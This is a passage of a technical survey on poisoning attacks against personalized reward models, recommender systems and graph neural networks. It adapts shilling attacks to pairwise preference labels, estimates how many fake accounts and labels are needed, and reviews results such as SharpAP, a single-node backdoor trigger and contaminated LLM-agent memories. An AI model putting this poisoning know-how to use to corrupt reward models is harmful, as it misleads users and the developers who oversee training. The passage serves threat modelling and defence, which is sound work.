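A preference label that promotes one answer also demotes the other, so a push attack is also a nuke attack. Star ratings lack this symmetry. Lam and Riedl's random profiles used a mean rating of 3.6 out of 5, so a fake rating of 1 is 2.6 points from the mean, while a fake 5 is only 1.4 points away.

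Pairwise labels also make it easier to promote an item while suppressing its competitors, which is difficult with ratings. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, considered an author who wants to do this for her own book among readers of the same genre. Fake profiles that gave the competing books low ratings would not resemble those readers, who like some of those books. An account that gives preference labels avoids this conflict by preferring competing booking sites to irrelevant answers, as the victims would, while preferring the target site to each competitor.

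To measure success, Wu and colleagues use the probability that a target answer gets at least as high a reward as a randomly drawn alternative. A personalized model has a different reward for each user, so the definition also needs a set of victims $V$. Averaging over them gives

$$F=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\Pr_x\big[r_v(c)\ge r_v(x)\big]$$

where $c$ is the target answer, $x$ is another answer to the same prompt and $r_v$ is user $v$'s reward. The choice of $V$ can hide an attack. Suppose the attacker makes the target answer win every comparison for 200 people, for whom it previously won none. Across all 10,000 users, $F$ rises by only 0.02.

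Attackers have good reasons to keep $V$ small. Lam and Riedl point out that recommending a heavy metal album to a lover of classical music might arouse suspicion, and Williams expects irrelevant recommendations to produce complaints. A narrow attack also avoids wasting accounts on people who would never use the booking site.

Disruption requires many more labels, at least when the attacker spreads them evenly. If honest users choose the better answer 73% of the time and 1% of all labels come from fake accounts that choose at random, the share of labels favoring the better answer falls to 72.8%. If those accounts always choose the worse answer, it falls to 72.3%. An attacker with so few accounts might do more harm by mixing the tastes of two groups within each account, so that the model separates the groups less well.

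### Six attacks on star ratings

The standard attacks differ mainly in how they fill the rest of the profile.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | Target | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Ratings near the overall mean | Highest or lowest | The overall mean |
| Average | None | Ratings near each item's own mean | Highest or lowest | The mean of every filler item |
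| Bandwagon | Very popular items, rated highest | As in the random attack | Highest | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items a chosen group likes, rated highest | Lowest rating | Highest | What the group likes |
| Reverse bandwagon | Widely disliked items, rated lowest | As in the random attack | Lowest | Which items are disliked |
| Love/hate | None | Highest rating | Lowest | Almost nothing |

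Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks with 25 to 100 fake users who rated every film. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues distinguish an attack's knowledge cost, the effort of learning about the system and its users, from its execution cost, the effort of creating the accounts and ratings. The average attack has a high knowledge cost because it requires the mean rating of each filler item. A bandwagon attack only requires knowing the current bestsellers, which many real users will have rated. For a segment attack on readers of children's fantasy, knowing about the Harry Potter books would be enough.

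The more an attacker knows, the more closely fake profiles can imitate real ones. Burke and colleagues describe a perfect-knowledge attack, in which the fake profiles match real ones except in how they treat the target. The favourite-item attack that Mobasher and colleagues describe applies the same idea to one victim, whose favourite items the attacker must know. Attackers may not need such detail, since O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the domain.

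### From star ratings to pairwise choices

An account that gives preference labels can't give filler items ratings near the average, because it only chooses between two answers. In the random attack, it would choose at random on the filler pairs. Each choice would agree with a given honest user half the time, so the filler would not make the account resemble anyone in particular. With six filler labels, only about one account in 64 would match a given user on all six.

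Here, the average attack means voting with the likely majority on every filler pair. This takes less inside knowledge than it does with films, since the attacker can often guess the more popular answer by reading both. The labels place the account near the general population but do little to distinguish one group from another. In the two-group test by Choi and colleagues, the groups were equal in size and, judging by the accuracy figures, disagreed on about half of the pairs, so there was no majority to copy on those pairs.

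A bandwagon attack needs some pairs to be much more popular than others. The CoPL survey assigns pairs at random, so no pair is much more popular than the rest. The attack could still work if an operator showed every new user the same few pairs first.

The reverse bandwagon and love/hate attacks lose most of what distinguishes them. An account that rejects a terrible answer has to prefer the alternative, as almost everyone would, so the selected labels in a reverse bandwagon attack match the majority vote. However, CoPL keeps separate links for rejected answers, which might still associate the target with the terrible ones. Love/hate filler is impossible because an account cannot prefer every answer. The attacker can only have the account reject the target and choose arbitrarily elsewhere.

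The segment attack survives almost intact. Williams defines its victims as the users who gave every selected item at least a minimum rating. An equivalent for preference labels is the set of users whom the model expects to agree with all of the account's selected labels:

$$V_S=\{v:\ \sigma(r_v(a)-r_v(b))\ge t\ \text{ for every selected label } a\succ b\}$$

where $t$ is a threshold such as 0.8. Suppose the attacker wants to reach people who like terse answers. The accounts choose the terse answer on pairs where tastes divide and use their remaining labels to promote the booking site. Pairs on which everyone agrees are less useful for reaching a particular group, though they make the account look ordinary. The low filler ratings of the original attack need no replacement, since each choice already rejects an alternative.

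Filler also becomes more useful to the attacker. A filler label that agrees with an honest user's helps hide the fake profile and makes it appear to share that user's taste, so the distinction between filler and selected items becomes less clear.

| Attack | Version with preference labels | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random choices on filler pairs | A weak attack with little resemblance to honest users |
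| Average | Likely majority choices on filler pairs | Most of the attack, with less inside knowledge required |
| Bandwagon | Majority choices on heavily labelled pairs | An attack that works only if some pairs are popular |
| Segment | A group's choices on pairs that divide users | Nearly everything |
| Reverse bandwagon | Rejection of bad answers and the target | Mostly an average attack |
| Love/hate | Rejection of the target, random choices elsewhere | A random attack, unless users rate single answers |
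| Perfect knowledge | A real user's labels plus target labels | Nearly everything, if the attacker can see the labels |

These entries follow from the form of the labels. Experiments would have to establish how much damage each version does to a particular model.

### Optimized, generated and machine-written profiles

Newer attackers search for the most effective fake data instead of following a fixed recipe. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, write this as an optimization problem with two levels:

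$$\max_{D_f} O(\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\,D_r\cup D_f)$$

Here $D_r$ is the real users' data, $D_f$ the data from a limited number of fake users, $L$ the training loss and $O$ the attacker's objective. In principle, the attacker retrains the model on each candidate set of fake data and keeps the set that gives the highest $O$. Gradient-based methods shorten the search by calculating which changes to the fake data would raise $O$. An attacker without access to the real model can practise on a surrogate model trained on whatever data they have.

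An attacker targeting a reward model could use $F$ as the objective. A preference label has only two values (or three if the operator allows ties), so the attacker can't change it in small steps. Wu and colleagues handle this by treating labels as continuous during the search, then converting them back to permitted values.

Wang and colleagues also decide how many fake users to assign to each victim, because some victims are harder to influence. Given a surrogate, their method simulates about ten attacks at each budget and counts how often the target enters the victim's recommendations. Without a surrogate, it counts three-step paths between the victim and the target item. In a preference graph, such a path goes from the victim to an answer they preferred, to another user who preferred it, and then to the target. A fake user who shares $k$ preferred answers with the victim and also prefers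 the target adds $k$ such paths. The path count closely tracked the predictions of a standard recommender, but it might work less well on a preference graph, where rejected answers matter too.

Generative attacks produce whole profiles. Recohut, a website on recommender systems, describes one in which a generator network produces fake profiles and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator's output is used to train the generator to produce profiles that are harder to detect. Other attacks copy real profiles. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes CopyAttack, which uses reinforcement learning to choose real users' profiles from one system and reproduce them in another. An attacker targeting a reward model could similarly copy from public preference datasets, although the labels transfer directly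 only if both systems use the same pairs.

According to the notes for a 2025 podcast, Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, attackers now use language models as well. These models are well suited to faking preference labels. Researchers already use them to simulate honest users with given tastes, and an attacker could do the same by describing a persona, showing the model each pair and recording its choice, except where the pair involves the target. Faking a film profile requires some knowledge of who likes which films, but a model can label a pair using only the text of the two answers. The account can also respond consistently to pairs the attacker has never seen, which is useful when the operator chooses what each account labels.

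### Who chooses the pairs

In shilling research, the attacker can usually rate any item. In a preference survey, the organizers may instead assign which pairs each account compares, and this changes what a small number of accounts can do.

Honest users in the two-group CoPL survey supply 80,000 labels on 25,993 pairs, an average of 3.08 per pair. A hundred fake accounts that each label eight randomly assigned pairs add only 0.03 labels per pair. If the assignments are independent, about 788 pairs receive at least one fake label, but only about 12 receive two or more. Fake labels outnumber honest ones on about 38 pairs, 36 of which have no honest labels.

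Suppose 260 of the pairs, or 1%, involve the booking site. On average, the hundred accounts would label about 8 of these in total, compared with about 800 honest labels on the same pairs. The other 792 fake labels can only help the accounts imitate honest users. Random assignment sharply limits direct promotion but leaves the attacker free to build accounts that resemble a group.

An attacker who chooses the pairs can do much more. Five fake labels on each of 160 pairs would outnumber the honest labels on about 128 of them. If the attacker can also see which pairs nobody has labelled, about 1,200 in this survey, they can supply the only label on 800 of them. Williams found that items with few ratings were the most vulnerable to shilling. But either plan uses the whole budget, leaving no labels for imitation unless the target pairs also happen to reveal the victims' tastes.

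A skip button weakens random assignment because the attacker's accounts can skip every pair that doesn't involve the target. If 1% of pairs involve the target, the hundred accounts would have to view about 80,000 pairs, or 800 each, to give 800 target labels. An operator who records skipped pairs could easily notice the skipping, but one who stores only completed labels would see nothing unusual in the number of labels per account.

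Thumbs-up buttons on a user's own conversations give the attacker still more control. The attacker writes the fake user's prompts, so they can choose the subject and ask for a reply that mentions the booking site. This lets them influence the answers as well as the labels, whereas Wu and colleagues assume an attacker can only flip labels, because the people who run a survey normally fix the answers in advance. A thumbs-up also applies to a single answer, so the operator has to supply the comparison, perhaps by generating a second reply to the same prompt. The love/hate attack becomes possible again if users can approve of everything except the target.

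If a fake account labels answers in private conversations and nobody else has judged the same answers, a graph like CoPL's contains no path from that account to an honest user. The labels can still affect honest users through the reward directions in LoRe or the shared adapter in CoPL's language model. An operator who combines survey labels with thumbs-up data should therefore consider the attacker's options separately for each source.

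### A threat-model checklist

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides an attacker's work into four stages: setting a goal, assessing knowledge and budget, analysing the victim system, and carrying out the poisoning. A threat model states what the defender assumes about each stage. For a personalized reward model, it should give the number of accounts and the number of labels separately, because the same 800 labels can have very different effects depending on how the attacker divides them among accounts.

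Williams treats extra ratings as cheap and extra accounts as expensive, since a site can require a human to complete each registration. In the simplified CoPL calculation above, the fake accounts' coefficient grows roughly as $\sqrt{sn}$, where $s$ is the number of accounts and $n$ their total number of labels, provided that the fake links barely change how many links each answer has. On a fixed budget, the coefficient is largest when the attacker spends half on accounts and half on labels. If an account costs as much as 20 labels, each account should give about 20. Harder registration would therefore lead the attacker to use fewer accounts with more labels in each, which a defense designed only for short profiles could miss. However, in one of the test settings used by Choi and colleagues, honest users give between 1 and 15 labels, so an account with 20 would stand out.

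The attacker's accounts must submit their labels before the training run they are meant to corrupt. To influence newcomers in CoPL, they must also be in the graph before the newcomers arrive. But submitting labels too quickly can expose them. Williams regards a profile with 100 ratings in one minute as almost certainly an attack.

The defender should also assume that the attacker can learn about the system. Burke and colleagues describe probing attacks, in which the attacker makes small changes and observes the results to work out which algorithm a recommender uses. An attacker could probe an assistant by submitting labels from one account and checking whether the answers shown to another account change. Burke and colleagues also argue that a recommender's security should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret.

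| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Promotion, demotion or disruption, and how much counts as success | The booking site wins half of its comparisons |
| Victims | Everyone, a group with a given taste, newcomers or one person | Users who like terse answers |
| Knowledge | Access to the algorithm, the pairs, other users' labels and the model's outputs | Algorithm and pairs, but no honest labels |
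| Accounts | Number and cost, and whether they are new, compromised, paid or genuine but coordinated | 100 new accounts |
| Labels per account | Typical number, minimum and maximum | 8 each |
| Choice of pairs | Assigned, assigned with skipping, freely chosen or created by the user | Assigned at random, no skipping |
| Timing | Labelling speed, and position relative to training runs and victims' arrival | Spread over the month before retraining |
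| Adaptation | Which defenses the attacker knows and can test against | Knows the detection method but not its threshold |

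## How much damage fake users do in recommender systems

Recommender systems offer the longest record of experiments on fake accounts that change what a model predicts for other people. Researchers usually take a public dataset of films, books or places, add fake users equal to about 1% of the real ones, retrain the recommender and count how many real users see a chosen item. In recent studies, each fake account typically adds one or two real users who see the item. On the largest catalogue, it took about 33 fake accounts to add one such user.

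### Choosing profiles by optimization

Finding the best fake profiles is a two-level problem, because the value of each choice depends on the model trained on it. There are also far too many choices to try them all. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacked a version of MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, that contained 3,232 films. The attack used 60 fake users with up to 38 films each, and there are more than $10^{5000}$ ways to fill those profiles.

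Attackers therefore improve the profiles in rounds, with a substitute (surrogate) model in place of the real one. A round has four steps:

1. Train the substitute on the real data and the current fake profiles.
2. Calculate how a small change to each entry in the fake profiles would alter the attack loss, treating the entries as continuous even though a user has either chosen a film or not.
3. Shift the entries in the direction that lowers the attack loss.
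4. Keep each fake user's 38 highest entries as choices and discard the rest.

One common attack loss is

$$L_{\text{atk}}=-\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{s_{u,t}}}{\sum_{v}e^{s_{u,v}}}$$

where $T$ is the set of target items and $s_{u,v}$ is the score of item $v$ for real user $u$. The loss falls as the targets' scores rise relative to those of all other items.

The second step is the hard one, because fake profiles affect real users' scores only through training. If training has reached a minimum of its own loss $L$, the chain rule gives

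$$\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dD_f}=-\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial D_f}$$

where $D_f$ is the fake data, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. The last factor measures how a change in the fake data alters the pull on the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a shift of the trained parameters, and the first factor gives the effect of the shift on the attack. A graph model adds a second term, since fake links also change message passing directly. Computing $H^{-1}$ is expensive for large models, so attackers approximate it or differentiate through the recorded training steps.

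The same formula yields influence functions, which estimate the effect of adding a single data point without retraining. Wang and Ge (2026) report in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* that attackers have used such estimates to make classifiers less fair. In the booking-site example, 975 of the 1,500 honest labels favour the plain answer and 525 favour the promotional one, so the fitted reward difference is log(975/525), or 0.62. A false label adds a gradient of 0.65, and the curvature of the loss is 1,500 × 0.65 × 0.35, or 341, so each false label shifts the difference by an estimated 0.65/341, or about 0.0019. For 50 false labels, the estimated shift is 0.095, close to the 0.091 found by refitting the model. The estimate is less accurate for larger attacks, predicting that 325 false labels would remove the whole difference when the attacker would actually need 450. Influence estimates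 are therefore useful for choosing among candidate labels, but a defender should retrain the model to measure a large attack.

Wang and Ge solve the two-level problem without gradients, aiming to widen the gap in recommendation quality between men and women. Their method chooses the items in each fake profile one at a time, retrains a substitute model at intervals and uses reinforcement learning to favour choices that helped the attack. It also chooses a gender for each fake profile, because a recommender designed for fairness may use that information. Someone could attack a personalized reward model in the same way to make its predictions worse for people with a particular taste. The gap can also widen because one group's predictions improve, so a tester should report the accuracy for each group.

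### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

Profiles that work on the substitute may fail on the real system, which can have a different architecture. Xie and colleagues try to prevent this with a third level of optimization:

$$\min_{D_f}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*+\delta)$$

Before each update of the fake profiles, their method, SharpAP, moves the substitute's trained parameters $\theta^*$ a short distance δ in the direction that harms the attack most. It then improves the profiles against this less favourable model. The attacker needs no additional information and little extra computation.

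In the main test, the attacker had the real users' data but did not know the victim model, and used a matrix factorization model called WRMF as the substitute. The targets were five randomly chosen films. The hit rate is the share of real users whose top 20 recommendations include at least one of these films. Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to RevAdv, an existing gradient-based attack.

| Victim model | No attack | Random profiles | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
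|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 6.20% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 2.96% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.16% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.75% | 1.96% | 2.29% |

Random profiles had almost no effect. Without an attack, the hit rate for LightGCN, a simple graph neural network, varied by about 0.7 percentage points between runs, so the gain from RevAdv alone is close to the noise. The 2.25-point gain with SharpAP is well above it. Earlier attacks transferred poorly. PGA, a 2016 gradient method designed for matrix factorization, raised the hit rate on WRMF to 6.72% but left BPR at 2.98%.

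Of the recommenders attacked, BPR is the most like a reward model. It learns from pairs of items using the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model, though the "rejected" item is usually just one the user has not chosen. RevAdv with SharpAP raised the hit rate by 48% on BPR and 54% on LightGCN, but by about 27% on WRMF. Xie and colleagues suggest that pairwise training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its data, but they did not test this explanation separately.

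Keeping the architecture secret gave little protection. Against a LightGCN victim, RevAdv reached 5.32% when the attacker's substitute model was also LightGCN and 4.91% when it was WRMF. SharpAP did slightly better with the mismatched substitute (6.42%) than with the matching one (6.08%). An operator should therefore assume that an attacker with similar preference data can practise on a different model.

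Xie and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the transfer. If the victim's parameters lie within a distance ε of the substitute's, and the attack loss is smooth with constant $K$, then

$$L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^v)\le L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)\rVert+\tfrac{1}{2}K\epsilon^2$$

SharpAP approximately minimizes the first two terms of the bound. The bound is weaker evidence of transfer than the experiments because it relies on an assumed distance between the models' parameters. Rotating all the embeddings of a matrix factorization model together leaves every score unchanged but can move the parameters a long way, so two models that make the same recommendations may be far apart by this measure.

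The target's popularity affects the damage more than the choice of attack does. RevAdv with SharpAP raised the hit rate on LightGCN from 8.13% to 13.26% for popular films. For unpopular films, the hit rate rose from 0.46% to 0.88%, a larger proportional increase that reached far fewer people.

Attackers can also concentrate the effect on a chosen group. Xie and colleagues changed the attack loss to reward high scores for the target items among women and penalize them among men. With popular targets and LightGCN as the victim, the hit rate in the top ten recommendations was 3.5 percentage points higher for women than for men before the attack and 6.3 points higher after it. With unpopular targets, the difference rose from zero to 0.75 points. A group defined by its tastes might be easier to reach than one defined by gender, because its members already have similar embeddings.

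### Smaller budgets and generated profiles

A budget of 1% is unrealistic for a service with millions of users, so some researchers have looked for attacks that need fewer accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) promotes an unappealing target item through a second item that the victims are more likely to accept. To choose this bridge item, the attacker briefly runs a poisoning attack for each candidate on a substitute model and picks the one whose attack loss falls most. The attacker then puts both items in the fake profiles and further optimizes the attack to promote the pair. A recommender that learns which items go together will tend to recommend the target to people who like the bridge item.

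On a set of Amazon book reviews with 21,965 users, ten fake accounts raised the target's hit rate in one group of similar readers from zero to 1.14%. An earlier attack with the same budget left it at zero. The published percentages for this group are all multiples of 0.095%, which would fit a group of about 1,050 readers. In that case, 1.14% is 12 readers. When the intended victims were a random third of all users, the rate was 0.40%, because no single bridge item suited them all. The attack worked better on people with similar tastes, and personalized reward models rely on such groups.

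The results for the smallest budget are weaker. On MovieLens-1M, the hit rate on WRMF rose from 5.82% to 6.20% with a single fake account. But two unattacked runs of the same model gave 5.36% and 5.82%, so the increase is smaller than the difference between those runs. With three accounts, the rate rose from 5.36% to 6.51%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

In a preference survey, the bridge could be a style of answer, such as the terse replies in the earlier example of a segment attack. A single answer can also be both terse and promotional, so an attacker who can influence the text of the answers could combine the two in one label, which isn't possible with films and books.

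Other attackers generate whole profiles. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in steps. The attackers first train a recommender on a quarter of the data to obtain embeddings. The diffusion model then generates embeddings of fake users, guided by the target item and by a real user who chose it. An extra term in the training loss keeps the fake users from clustering. The method then converts each embedding into a list of items, with lengths that vary as real users' lists do.

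On MovieLens-100K, which has 942 users, nine such accounts raised the share of users whose top 50 LightGCN recommendations included an unpopular target from 1.01% to 2.20%. Random profiles raised it to 1.70%, so the elaborate method contributed less than half of the gain. Random profiles probably did better here than in the tests by Xie and colleagues because the targets were unpopular, and an item with hardly any real links has little to counteract a few fake ones. Qiao and colleagues report much larger proportional gains on MovieLens-1M and Douban, a Chinese dataset. However, the published ranking scores there often exceed the hit rates, which is impossible under the usual definitions, so the MovieLens-100K figures are safer to use.

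The table converts the hit rates into numbers of people to make the studies easier to compare. This conversion assumes that each rate applies to every user in the dataset or target group. The figures for Xie and colleagues are for RevAdv with SharpAP.

| Study | Dataset and victim model | Items | Fake accounts | Hit rate | Extra viewers | Viewers per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 3,232 | 60 | 4.17% to 6.42% | 135 | 2.3 |
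| Xie and colleagues | Gowalla, LightGCN | 14,007 | 131 | 0.99% to 2.13% | 150 | 1.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | Amazon-book, LightGCN | 91,599 | 526 | 0.158% to 0.188% | 16 | 0.03 |
| Mao and colleagues | Amazon books, WRMF, one group | 20,679 | 10 | 0% to 1.14% | 12 | 1.2 |
| Qiao and colleagues | MovieLens-100K, LightGCN | 1,447 | 9 | 1.01% to 2.20% | 11 | 1.2 |

These returns are modest, especially on Amazon-book, where each target competes with more than 90,000 other titles for 20 slots. The return was much higher on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, even though Gowalla has more than four times as many items as MovieLens-1M, so catalogue size explains only part of the difference.

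Proportional gains can give a very different impression. An attack published in 2018 on recommenders that rank items by random walks through a graph used 1% fake users and, in some settings, got the target item shown to 580 times as many users. An increase that large is possible only if fewer than 0.2% of users saw the item before the attack. People testing a reward model should report the starting rate and the number of people affected as well as the ratio.

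### How the shared structure changes the damage

The design of the graph model may make an attack easier. Many recent recommenders add graph contrastive learning to cope with sparse data. During training, the system makes two slightly altered versions of the graph or its embeddings, then pulls each node's two embeddings together and pushes the embeddings of different nodes apart.

In *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that graph contrastive learning can make unpopular items easier for attackers to promote. They added randomly filled fake profiles to three datasets and compared LightGCN with four contrastive models. The contrastive models kept their overall accuracy, so an operator who monitored only average accuracy would have concluded that they were robust. But the attackers' target items gained more exposure in these models than in LightGCN.

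The proposed cause lies in the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the embeddings vary along a set of perpendicular directions. In LightGCN, a few directions account for most of the variation. Popular items and active users cluster together, and unpopular items lie far from most users. Contrastive training spreads the variation more evenly, which brings unpopular items closer to everyone. For a graph with $N$ nodes, Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the contrastive loss:

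$$L_{\text{con}}<N\,(q_{\max}+\log N)-(q_1+q_2+\dots+q_d)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $q_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of one altered version multiplied by the $i$-th singular value of the other, and $q_{\max}$ is the largest of these products. The bound falls as the largest product shrinks and the sum of all the products grows, so it favours an even distribution. However, the derivation assumes that both versions vary along the same directions. Training also minimizes the loss itself, which may not follow the bound.

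Results from other studies are mixed. Contrastive learning made practically no difference in one test by Xie and colleagues, where the same attack on unpopular films added 0.42 percentage points to the hit rate of LightGCN and 0.44 points to that of SGL, a contrastive model.

Wang and colleagues also designed CLeaR, an attack that assumes full knowledge of the victim model and evens out the singular values further while promoting the target. On Douban, it raised the hit rate of one contrastive model to 0.36%, compared with 0.26% for random profiles, a difference of about three of the 2,831 users. On Epinions, a larger set of product reviews, the rates for another model were 2.24% and 1.64%, a difference of about 280 users. CoPL, as published, has no contrastive term, but a developer might add one because preference graphs are so sparse. A developer who does should measure how fake accounts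 affect individual target answers as well as accuracy.

The most striking result on graph recommenders comes from a different kind of attack, in which Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) connected one fake user to 20 target items (*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*). On all four datasets, at least 99% of the intended victims then had target items in their top ten. The competing attacks used far more accounts, and the best of them reached 81% to 87% of the victims with 10% fake users.

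This attack requires control over the recommender's training, so opening one account is not enough. Li and colleagues train the recommender together with the generator of the fake user, so that the model learns to react strongly when that user appears. The model behaves almost normally until the fake user is added. After that, the share of its top 20 recommendations that users had really chosen is 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points lower than for a clean model. This is a backdoor, a hidden response that the attacker builds into the model during training. It is a realistic danger for operators who download a trained graph model from an untrusted source or let an outside contractor train one. An attacker who can only submit labels does not control the training objective.

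Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, varied the amount of sharing directly. In their system, a language model plays every user and every film, and each agent keeps a written memory. When a user agent judges films, the user and film agents update their memories, so text planted in one agent can spread to others. The researchers compromised a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents, then measured the share of the remaining agents whose memories had picked up the planted content.

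The researchers raised the number of films each user considers at a time from one to three. They also cut the catalogue from 200 films to 50 for the same 100 users, so that more users shared each film. In an attack that spread misinformation, both changes raised the final contamination of film agents. Contamination of user agents followed no steady pattern and sometimes fell as connections increased. In a second attack, which spread instructions that blocked the agents' normal work, considering two or three films led to more contamination than considering one, but two and three ended at about the same level. A faster initial spread did not always lead to a higher final level.

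These agents pass on text, whereas a graph neural network passes on numbers, and a quarter is a very large share to compromise. Another language model judged most of the contamination, and Hu and colleagues did not fully check its judgments against human ones. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that removing connections will reliably protect users. Someone running a preference survey faces a similar choice when deciding how many pairs to include. A smaller pool links each fake account to more people but also puts more honest labels on each pair. The net effect probably has to be measured for each model, separately for users and answers.

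### From catalogue items to written answers

These results apply most directly to the first stage of CoPL, because its graph network scores a fixed set of answers using message passing and a pairwise loss, much as LightGCN scores films. The language model in the second stage takes the text of each answer as input, which could either weaken an attack or extend it to answers that nobody has labelled.

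In most recommenders, every item has its own embedding, so a few fake choices can move an unpopular item without affecting anything else. A model that reads text instead learns about features that many answers share. According to the influence estimate, one false label shifts the fitted reward difference by about $1/(n(1-p))$, where $n$ is the number of honest labels on the comparison and $p$ is the share of them that oppose the attacker. With ten honest labels on one stored answer and $p=0.65$, the shift is 0.29. If the model pools 1,500 honest labels on all answers with the same feature, the shift is 0.0019, or 150 times smaller, but it applies to every answer with that feature, including ones the assistant has not yet written.

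*The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) analyses a recommender in which text similarity spreads an effect in this way. The system multiplies a post's similarity to the user's profile by one plus its average similarity to the posts the user recently liked. A post with similarities of 0.7 to the profile and 0.9 to the liked posts scores 1.33. It ranks above a post that fits the profile better, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, which scores 1.20. An attacker can use this to lead a user, one post at a time, towards content that the system would not otherwise have shown. The paper studies one simulated user at a time, so the effect does not pass between people. In a reward model with a shared basis, a similar effect could reach every user who gives weight to the altered direction.

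A recommender can always recommend a given film, but an assistant can show a promotional answer only if the language model writes one. Suppose 1% of its drafts mention the booking site. With best-of-16 sampling, at least one draft will mention the site for about 15% of questions, so even a completely corrupted reward model can't promote it in a larger share of answers. This limit no longer holds if the developer also trains the language model on the corrupted reward, because the model will then write more promotional drafts. However, a promotional draft has to beat only 15 others, whereas a promoted book on Amazon-book has to reach the top 20 among more than 90,000 titles.

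The recommender experiments may underestimate the harm to people who have given few labels. Xie and colleagues removed Gowalla users with fewer than 15 recorded visits and Amazon-book users with fewer than ten interactions, and Mao and colleagues removed anyone with fewer than five interactions. The remaining users in Xie and colleagues' three datasets averaged 33 to 57 interactions, while users in the smaller CoPL survey gave only eight labels each. When a user has few links, each one contributes more to their embedding, so a fake neighbour could have more effect. The published hit rates are averages over all users, so they can't show whether users with few links were affected more.

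All of these tests also use stored data and measure the damage after a single round of training. Mao and colleagues point out that a real attacker would have to pay for accounts and avoid several kinds of fraud detection, so their results do not show what would happen on a large commercial platform. If real users rejected the promoted answers, their new labels would begin to correct the model at the next training run, but if the answers were good enough for users to accept, those labels would reinforce the attack at no further cost to the attacker.

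## How much damage poisoning does to graph neural networks

Researchers who attack graph neural networks can measure how far the effect of a false link spreads by counting wrong predictions for nodes that the attacker never touched. Most of them use node classification on citation graphs such as Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. Each node is a scientific paper, described by which words from a fixed list it contains, and each link is a citation. The network predicts every paper's subject. During training it sees the whole graph but the subjects of only 10% to 20% of the papers. PolBlogs, another common test, is a graph of political blogs with two classes and no word features.

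The usual victim is the graph convolutional network (GCN), published in 2017, which runs two rounds of message passing:

$$Z=\text{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\text{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(1)})\,W^{(2)}\big),\qquad \hat A_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}$$

Here $X$ holds the nodes' features, $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are trained weights, and $d_u$ is the number of links of node $u$. The entry $\hat A_{uv}$ has this value when $u$ and $v$ share a link or are the same node, and is zero otherwise. CoPL normalizes its messages in much the same way. The best-known attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and mostly used graphs of 1,000 to 20,000 nodes, so their figures are historical benchmarks rather than estimates for current systems.

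### Changing only the victim's neighbours

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which tries to change the prediction for one chosen node. In the indirect version, the attacker controls five random neighbours of that node and edits their features and links without manipulating the node itself.

Nettack chooses its changes using a simplified network that omits the ReLU function and computes class scores as $\hat A^2XW$. At each step it calculates how every permitted change would alter the gap between the score of the victim's true class and that of the highest-scoring wrong class, and it keeps the most damaging change. It rejects changes that would noticeably alter how links are distributed across the graph or give a paper an implausible combination of words. The number of changes allowed is the victim's number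 of links plus two. Zügner and colleagues then retrained the full GCN on the altered graph and counted the victims it still classified correctly.

| Dataset | No attack | Indirect Nettack | Random links to the victim | Direct Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90% | 67% | 61% | 1% |
| Citeseer | 88% | 62% | 60% | 2% |
| PolBlogs | 93% | 86% | 36% | 6% |

Linking the victim to random nodes of other classes did more harm on all three graphs than well-chosen indirect changes did, so access to the victim's own links mattered more than a good search. The indirect attack needed knowledge of roughly 75% of the graph, while the direct one worked with 10%. Half of the victims were the nodes that the simplified network had classified with the most or the least confidence, so the victims were not a random sample.

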